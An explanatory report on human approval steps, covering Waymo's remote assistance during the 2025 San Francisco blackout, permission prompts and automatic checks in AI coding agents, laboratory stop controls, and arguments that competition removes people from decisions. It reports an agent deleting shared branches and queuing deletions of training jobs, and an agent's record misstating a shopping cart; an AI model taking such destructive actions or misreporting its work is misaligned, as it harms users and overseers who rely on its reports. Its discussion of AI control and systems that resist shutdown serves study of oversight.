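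How much further brokers push for speed depends partly on how their customers choose quotes. C.H. Robinson's pricing software already sends quotes directly into 44 systems that shippers use to manage freight or other business. If such a system booked the first acceptable quote, a broker could lose a load by a second, and no employee could check the price in time. If the system collected quotes for ten minutes and chose the best, a broker would gain nothing by answering in 32 seconds and would have time to have an employee check any price that looked wrong.

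## Robotaxis waiting for human confirmation in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a surge of requests for human advice from the robotaxis of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. A robotaxi that stops to ask for advice may block the road and delay everyone behind it, whereas a freight broker that holds back an odd-looking quote until an employee has read it risks losing one load.

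### How a car asks for advice

Waymo calls its system *remote assistance*. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to a pool of assistants, and software routes it to someone trained for that type of request. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path, and the car's software determines whether to follow the advice. Assistants do not steer the cars or watch them between questions.

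In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Median one-way latency was 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. About half the assistants work in the Philippines.

Those figures leave out the time a person takes to look at the scene and reply. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car meanwhile keeps working on the problem and resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.

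Most of these questions are not approval gates, because the car can carry on without a reply. Dark traffic signals can be an exception. Waymo's cars treat them as four-way stops, but during the San Francisco blackout they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go and waited for an answer.

### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that traffic signals were failing by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. At about 5 p.m., their requests for human confirmation rose far above normal and a backlog formed. Some cars waited at intersections for answers, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its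 service at 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes problems both before and after that hour. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was in the way. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. Another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, because stopping passenger service did not move cars that were already stuck.

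Emergency dispatchers trying to clear the road called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo later said that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline.

SFMTA cautions that the robotaxis' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout itself, which raised emergency calls by about 40%. But the delays that Waymo's cars did cause mostly hurt patients, bus passengers and other drivers rather than Waymo.

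### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars manually in at least 63 cases. The 1,500 figure must count stops, because Waymo had only 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. According to Waymo, those vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer.

More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some had nothing to do with dark signals, since a car stuck behind other traffic for two minutes could also count, so the total may overstate how many cars were waiting for a person. A two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop also count the same. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

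KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, in addition to 62 that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved. City records, however, show at least four incidents in which first responders moved driverless cars.

### When every car asks the same question

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent that evening, but an example with invented numbers shows how a backlog can form. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car needs an answer about once an hour, independently of the other cars. About seven assistants are busy on average, and all 20 are almost never busy at once.

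Now suppose the power fails and each car reaches a dark signal after every five minutes of driving. The requests have a common cause, so they arrive together, unlike those in the simple queue model used earlier for a single reviewer. The result depends on how often the cars ask:

| Share of dark signals where a car asks | Mean time to an answer | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 30 seconds | 16 |
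| 40% | 7.5 minutes | 300 |
| 100% | 15 minutes | 600 |

When cars ask for confirmation at 20% of signals, the team keeps up. At 40%, cars that got prompt answers would send about 60 requests a minute, more than the team can handle. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the others send only 40 a minute. Doubling the share of signals therefore makes the number of waiting cars almost 20 times larger.

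In the last row, answering every question promptly would keep about 73 assistants busy, compared with seven on a normal day. In the middle row, the company could instead clear the queue by taking half the cars off the road or halving the number of questions.

The actual bottleneck is harder to identify. Even if all 7,000 crossings happened between noon and 5:55 p.m., they averaged only about 20 a minute. If every crossing had needed confirmation, 70 assistants could have spent three and a half minutes on each. The requests may have been tightly bunched after 5 p.m., or cars may have sent requests about many other things, such as the traffic jams. Far fewer than 70 assistants may also have been free and trained to answer, since the same pool serves other cities.

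In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises another possibility, that companies may be bad at sorting requests when there are more than their staff can handle. He also points to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering a car at the back of such a line is useless until the car in front has moved, so a system that treats each request separately can waste much of its assistants' time.

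### Crossing dark signals "more decisively"

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars request confirmation less often. It said it had introduced the confirmation step out of caution when its service was new, and that the step had worked in smaller outages. It then updated the software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross dark signals "more decisively".

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives every car there the same information. If a person does the marking, one decision can replace hundreds of nearly identical ones. Waymo also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can react sooner. At the March hearing, it described more training for hotline staff, a system for deciding which problems to handle first, and better staffing for major incidents, but it gave no figures for the extra staff.

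The cars' safety without confirmation depends on how often assistants used to tell them to wait. According to KQED, Waymo said its cars crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident. But some crossed only after a person approved, so that record does not show how they would have done alone. If assistants almost always approved, the check added delay and prevented few mistakes, but Waymo has not published how often they told cars to wait.

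Competition probably had little to do with this change, since a rival gains hardly any passengers from a few minutes' delay at a dark signal. The approval step had become a public nuisance, and keeping it during large outages would have meant paying for many more assistants or running fewer cars.

SFMTA wanted regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where cars stop and for how long. The fire and emergency management departments also wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to that at the hearing.

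### What a car does when nobody answers

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, says that a truck's safety must not depend on a reply from remote staff (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody responds, for whatever reason, the truck has to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo's cars have a similar rule for a lost connection: they can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. In the blackout, however, the problem was slow answers. A car that is still connected and in the queue may have no rule for ending the wait, even if the answer is 20 minutes away. With a time limit, the car would respond to a long wait as it does to a lost connection.

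Smith argues that this behaviour affects how much autonomy a company can claim. A *level 4* system can drive within set conditions and reach safety without a person taking over. Smith says a car fits that description if it keeps moving safely or pulls over while it waits for help. If it instead pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it is arguably better described as level 3, which relies on a person to step in.

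Aurora's letter states a requirement but does not report how the trucks perform when many of them need help at once. The rule may be harder to follow in a city. A freeway usually has a shoulder, but a car first in line at an intersection may have to cross it before pulling over, and crossing is the action it requested confirmation for. Hundreds of cars trying to pull over could also fill the kerbs.

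Zoox, another robotaxi company, tries to prevent the queue from forming. It told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add staff, move requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Running fewer cars costs the company fares, but it works even if nobody knows why requests are rising. Waymo did the same when it suspended its service, almost an hour after the surge began.

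### Slow connections and wrong answers

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, criticises all seven for refusing to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate how large an emergency the staff could handle.

Markey also found that average one-way transmission times ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at one company. No federal standard limits these delays. He cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has found the equivalent threshold for remote advice. Waymo's cars brake and steer for themselves while they wait, so they should tolerate longer delays than a remotely driven car.

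Transmission time was also a negligible part of the delay in San Francisco. A message to the Philippines and back takes about half a second, while the shortest stop Waymo counted lasted 120 seconds. Moving every assistant to the United States would have saved about a fifth of a second per exchange.

Markey's finding on wrong advice is more worrying. Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions, but Markey cites a case under investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped on 12 January for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past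 the bus. There was no crash, and the findings are preliminary.

Markey asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause, because the bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed.

The case exposes a weakness in letting the car make the final decision. A car can reject advice that conflicts with what it detects, such as a path through a cyclist, but it is much less able to catch a wrong answer to a question it could not resolve itself. Here the car had correctly stopped, and the human answer made the outcome worse. Five other vehicles, apparently with human drivers, also passed the bus, so remote staff were not the only ones to make this mistake.

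### Rules and incidents later in 2026

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require reports on immobilised vehicles, and let the state limit a company's fleet. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

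These rules address the 53-minute phone call more directly than the backlog of confirmation requests behind it. The department's summary includes no limit on how long a car may wait for a response to such a request. An order to leave an area may also have little effect on a car waiting for confirmation to cross the next intersection.

Waiting can also disable a car. Over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymos idling in San Francisco's gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

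Waymo acted earlier when a storm hit the Bay Area on 18 November. It had reduced its fleet in advance and paused service around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Storms can be forecast, so this was an easier test than a sudden blackout.

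Other failures in 2026 came from cars that kept going when they should have stopped. A May recall covered cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In July, Waymo reported that its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

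Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one followed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes since the start of October, none of which caused a collision or injury. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

The second recall is directly relevant to the blackout fix. Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police often direct traffic by hand during power cuts, and that they did so in San Francisco that December. A car that crosses dark signals without asking for human confirmation must therefore also recognise an officer telling it to wait. Waymo has not publicly linked the fault behind the recall to the update, but a human assistant looking through the car's cameras might have noticed the officer.

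## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A *coding agent* uses a language model to write and change software. When it stops to wait for permission, it mostly delays its own user, unlike a robotaxi, which can block a street while waiting for an answer. The model reads the user's request and the relevant files, then chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command. It uses the result to choose the next action, and continues until it judges the task finished. For example, if a test fails, the agent can edit the code and run the test again.

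Reading a file is usually harmless, but a command can delete a database or publish private code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore used to ask for approval before every file edit and *shell command* (an instruction to the operating system) unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this as a cautious default that prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default with an automatic check for individual and team subscribers.

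### The cost of an unanswered prompt

Permission prompts leave a coding agent idle until someone answers, and they interrupt that person if they are doing other work. A ten-minute wait usually makes little difference to the value of the finished code, since no rival or attacker makes the work urgent.

How long an agent sits idle at permission prompts depends mostly on whether the user is watching. Suppose a task takes two hours and includes 30 prompts. A user who watches the screen and answers each prompt in five seconds adds two and a half minutes. A user who does other work and takes five minutes to notice each prompt adds two and a half hours, more than doubling the length of the task. An agent left running overnight may stop at the first prompt and wait there until morning.

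Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users who adopted the automatic check produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of changes submitted for review). The figure may overstate the benefit, because early adopters may already have had more work that suited an agent.

### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code. New users auto-approve every action in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a *turn* is the work Claude does between receiving a message and stopping.

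A beginner who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt the agent. An experienced user who monitors the agent without approving each action has to step in while it is working. The interruption rate doesn't show how many mistakes experienced users catch, though, because some interruptions may only add a detail the user forgot.

Experience may not be the cause either. The Greek Courier's reprint of the study includes a caveat that some users may just be adjusting cautious default settings to suit themselves. The data on automatic approval also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day, so the experienced group consists of unusually heavy users.

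In late September 2025, one turn in 1,000 lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January, one in 1,000 lasted over 45 minutes. But the median turn took only about 45 seconds, according to jc-aiwiki's summary, so most users had little reason to leave the screen. Models have improved since then, and long unattended tasks are probably more common now.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

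### What a 97% acceptance rate can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's figure had risen to 97%. Both figures exclude commands that ran without a prompt, and they cover only Claude Code, so they may not hold for other companies' agents.

Anthropic suspects that many users click "approve" by reflex, but the acceptance rate alone can't establish this. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of commands, which is more than real users do, and someone who read nothing would accept 100%. The rate mostly reflects how often the agent proposes acceptable commands. The fall in refusals could mean that Claude improved, that users became less careful, or both.

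The refusal rate limits how many dangerous commands users can be catching. If users refuse 3% of commands and more than 3% are dangerous, they must be approving some dangerous ones. They may also refuse harmless commands because they have changed their minds about the task, in which case even fewer of the refusals would catch real mistakes.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything out of habit. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command that runs a test.

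### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Measuring how many mistakes people catch requires knowing where the mistakes are. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run.

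Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published totals allow a fuller comparison:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped only six more commands than the automatic check alone, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Citigroup's trader similarly clicked past hundreds of warnings.

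The testers had no project of their own to lose, so a developer whose database is at risk may read more carefully. The experiment also did not compare how often people and software wrongly block harmless commands. Anthropic ran the experiment while preparing to change its default, so the company had an interest in the result. Even so, real developers would have to be far more attentive than these testers to match the automatic check.

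Data from real use suggest the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These figures are harder to interpret because a language model graded the harm and users who approve actions manually may have been doing different work.

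An earlier test used real mistakes instead of planted ones: 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than Anthropic's employees wanted. The automatic check missed about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The company concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to systems that customers or colleagues depend on.

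### Faster review without better review

People might review better if agents explained their work more clearly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with 12 participants each. The studies tested Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, so the results may not carry over fully to code.

In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once, using the agent's ordinary record of its steps. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical errors, the person and the agent together got 16 wrong. On the hardest task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 were wrong. On another task, a participant believed the agent's record that it had put three items in a shopping cart, though the cart held only two.

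The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers did not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were also more confident with the new interface that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. If the result holds, better displays make review faster without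 helping people catch many more errors, and make people more confident in the agent when they miss one.

### Keeping reviewers able to review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time, though their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own. Someone who supervises an agent does less of the work and slowly loses the skill needed to notice its mistakes. In 1983 Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation", because the better the machine becomes, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Experienced programmers, for example, may treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

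The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits Mitchell and colleagues' argument about fatigue, but the study covered a single session, so it can't show whether programmers lose skill over months or years. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and give users better ways to catch up on what an agent has done, and they want employers to rotate reviewers and help them keep their skills. These measures would take time or add to wages, which works against the reason for using an agent.

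*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes testing reviewers directly, as well as tracking their approval times and rejection rates. A firm would occasionally plant a wrong but harmless action and measure how many reviewers catch it.

Planted actions are probably the most useful part of this proposal, since a careless reviewer can improve their rejection rate by refusing requests at random. But measuring a reviewer's catch rate precisely requires many planted actions. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. At one planted action a day, collecting those 20 results for a single reviewer would take a working month.

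### The case for slowing agents on purpose

A few well-timed pauses might achieve more than a prompt before every command. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre et al., 2026) separates *speed*, the amount of software a team produces per unit of time, from *pace*, how that speed varies over time. *Deliberate pacing* means adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that people can oversee it meaningfully. For example, an agent might run freely for an hour, then wait for a person to consider a decision that much of the later work depends on.

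An agent might choose an outside software component and then write other parts of the program and their tests around it. A developer who reviews only the finished work can still object to the choice, but changing it then means redoing everything built on it. Asking too early is also a problem, because the developer may not yet know enough to choose. One review can't always replace another, since checking the code carefully won't help if the agent misunderstood what the customer wanted.

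Reichel and colleagues base their case partly on 20 academic and other sources about slow software development. Most of these sources assume that people write the code themselves, so developers think about a feature while they build it. An agent can build the same feature in minutes, but a person still needs time to consider whether it is worth having, and the process no longer includes that time unless somebody sets it aside.

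The researchers have not yet run the experiments they propose. They searched for reasons why people slow down, so they were unlikely to find many cases where slowing down wasted time. According to two of the sources, though, a company in a fast-changing market may need to release something adequate quickly and improve it later.

The best evidence for plan review may be Anthropic's finding that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions, which suggests that they engage more when asked about the direction of the work. Plan review may also take less of their time. In a hypothetical example, answering 100 prompts at ten seconds each takes about 17 minutes and interrupts the user 100 times, while reading the plan carefully takes five minutes in one sitting. However, the plan won't reveal a dangerous command that the agent generates later.

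### What replaces the prompts

Companies can set limits before an agent starts. In a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer, the agent can work freely but can't reach anything outside. This is safe but inconvenient, since many tasks need the internet or a shared system, and somebody has to configure each exception. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a written specification of everything an application built from agents may do. Separate software would enforce the specification while the agents run, and would pause for a person at chosen points. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of the main mechanisms.

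Automatic checks approve or block individual actions. Claude Code can read files without a check, and can also edit files within the project, because the user can undo those edits with *version control*, which stores earlier versions of the code. A second model checks most other actions. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user, which is a simple form of adjustable autonomy. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. According to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can also pass approvals to a separate reviewer agent.

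People then review the finished work. Anthropic reports that the vehicle company Nuro leaves agents running overnight and has pull requests ready for review by morning. Osmani describes a shift towards evidence that the agent can supply, such as passing tests and screenshots. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both, so a person still needs to check that the tests measure the right thing. Work can also pile up waiting for review. A team that produces 25% more pull requests has 25% more to read, and may start approving those by reflex too.

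### Commands that finish before anyone can react

Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes is too late to prevent some mistakes. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a software project) from a shared server. In the company's adapted account, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent listed the server's branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

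Anthropic treats this kind of deletion as irreversible, though it does not report how long the deletion took or whether colleagues still had copies. A command like this normally finishes within seconds, so a user watching the screen would have had almost no chance to interrupt it. Interrupting works when an agent goes wrong over many steps, but if a single command does all the damage, preventing it requires a safeguard that acts before the command runs.

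In a later case at Anthropic, the automatic check did flag Claude's commands before they ran. Claude had tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. A permission prompt would also have paused the commands, but in such a long session, the user might already have seen dozens of prompts that day.

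Commands that can do irreversible damage are a small share of what an agent runs, so a company could keep human approval for them without slowing the agent much. But they are hard to recognise. A command that deletes the only copy of a customer's data can look almost identical on the screen to one that deletes a temporary file.

### Halting and waiting at the laboratories

The companies that build these models also use them as agents in their own research, and some have begun to accept delays for safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolating models during research and monitoring them closely once staff start to use them. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks model jobs across the company's research computers. When a job causes concern, the system halts its output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

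According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a job needs permission each time it requests more output from a model, and the control system denies permission once the job is marked for stopping. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because computers temporarily store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working towards an instant stop. If the control system fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again.

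Thirty-five seconds is much faster than Knight Capital's 45 minutes, but if 1,000 copies of an agent each act every five seconds, they still take 7,000 more actions before they stop. The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice a problem and decide to intervene. Monitoring models can pause some jobs themselves, but others need a human decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged job if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the job keeps running while staff check, it can take far more actions in that time than in the final 35 seconds.

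These safeguards add overhead even when nothing goes wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected its new security controls, announced in August, to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

Anthropic is also trying a delay that doesn't depend on an alert. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. He described the wait as an experiment. The more a model would speed up that research, the more progress the company loses by waiting. It would lose just under three days of progress if the model would speed up the research by 20%, and 14 days if it would double the speed.

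## The argument that competition removes people from decisions

Anthropic's 14-day wait gives two weeks to any rival that uses its own new model immediately. Several researchers argue that pressure of this kind could eventually take people out of most important decisions. In outline, the argument is:

1. An organisation that removes human approval from a decision gains an advantage over those that keep it.
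2. Its rivals have to do the same, or they lose customers, money or power.
3. Once most organisations have made the change, it is hard to reverse.
4. People therefore lose control of these decisions, even if every organisation would have preferred to keep it.

Competition can remove people from decisions even if nobody wants that and no AI system malfunctions. Similarly, the two trading firms in the earlier example both bought faster equipment, although both would have earned more if neither had.

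### Three versions of the argument

The AI researcher Andrew Critch set out one version of this argument in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his main fictional scenario, companies buy software that advises managers and gradually let it manage. Companies that automate less fall behind. The automated ones trade mostly with each other, too fast for human-run banks to keep up, and regulators lose track of them. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

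In one of Critch's variants, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate to keep up. Some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. The ending is always the same, and Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. If competition works like this, making one company safe achieves little, because another takes its place. The stories illustrate the claim but are not evidence for it, since Critch chose how they end. He also cites policy research which found that companies have sometimes competed to be safer, and that competition probably works differently across industries.

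*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how a company might drop human approval without deciding to give up control. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, but after months or years without finding a mistake, they stop checking to save effort.

A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. If a reviewer checks 1,000 of an agent's decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, even if the reviewer never misses an error. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 unchecked decisions a day would get about three wrong daily.

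Hendrycks mainly adds the idea that the process is a form of evolution. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later generations resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies use different systems, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects selection to favour systems that spread at people's expense. For example, a system that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

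But these conditions don't determine which traits win. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer lost its users partly because of its reputation for being slow and vulnerable to attack, so selection in that market favoured security. Whether selection favours AI systems that act without approval depends on what buyers, courts and regulators reward. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition that drives selection, but says that coordination would have to be unprecedented.

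Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of why the change might be hard to reverse. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does their work, people lose the influence that refusing gave them. States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and so have less reason to listen to them.

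Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Companies that profit from automation could also spend some of their profits lobbying against rules that would bring people back into decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard mandatory human oversight mostly as a stopgap. The more a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others.

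*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI, sometimes without saying so. A long slowdown would undermine the most extreme predictions, in which AI replaces people in nearly every role. It would matter much less where existing software already makes keeping an approval step a competitive disadvantage.

### From flash crash to flash war

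Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares future wars to the Flash Crash, in which trading programs reacted to each other faster than people could intervene. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides might do the same, turning a small clash into a *flash war* before any commander understood what was happening. Neither side can fully test its weapons against the enemy's in advance. A country that distrusts such weapons may still adopt them if its enemy's are faster.

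Militaries already leave some firing decisions to machines. Since at least the 1980s, some warships and air-defence units have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles that arrive too quickly for people to respond. A person switches the mode on, and the machine then chooses what to fire at. Militaries have rarely used these modes in combat, and in 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

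The comparison with markets is weakest on halts. An exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel trades afterwards. CNAS (2018), the think tank where Scharre works, pointed out that battlefields have no such fail-safe. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that militaries should nevertheless learn from the markets' automatic halts. A country could build halts into its own weapons, but using them would leave it exposed if the enemy kept firing. Traders lose little by obeying a market-wide halt because it stops their rivals too. Two countries would have to agree on a halt in advance and find a way to verify each other's compliance.

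Some differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Missiles and drones need time to reach their targets, and each side has a limited number of them, although cyberattacks face neither constraint. Both countries would probably lose from an accidental war, whereas the winner of a trading race makes money. Trading firms find out within days whether a faster system pays. Scharre says militaries are often conservative because they can't be sure what works until they fight. In peacetime, militaries therefore face little of the selection that Hendrycks describes, though fear of falling behind may still lead them to remove people from decisions.

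The damage, however, could be far worse than in the 2010 flash crash, because a ceasefire would not reverse any deaths, whereas most share prices recovered within about half an hour.

Human approval can prevent an accidental war if the person has time to think and is free to refuse. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, partly because it was new and he distrusted it, and because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. Defense One (2015) calls a person in this role a "human circuit breaker". Critch gives a counterexample in which two countries order their officers to retaliate whenever a detector reports an attack. A false alarm then starts a war whether an officer or a computer responds to it.

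### What US policy requires

The United States does not require a person to approve each use of force by an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires their design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level that fits every case. An official quoted by Breaking Defense said the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. Senior officers often say that people should stay in the loop, but Scharre points out that this is not official policy.

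In practice, a commander may exercise the judgement the directive requires when deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets. The directive also does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, which could act faster than any physical weapon.

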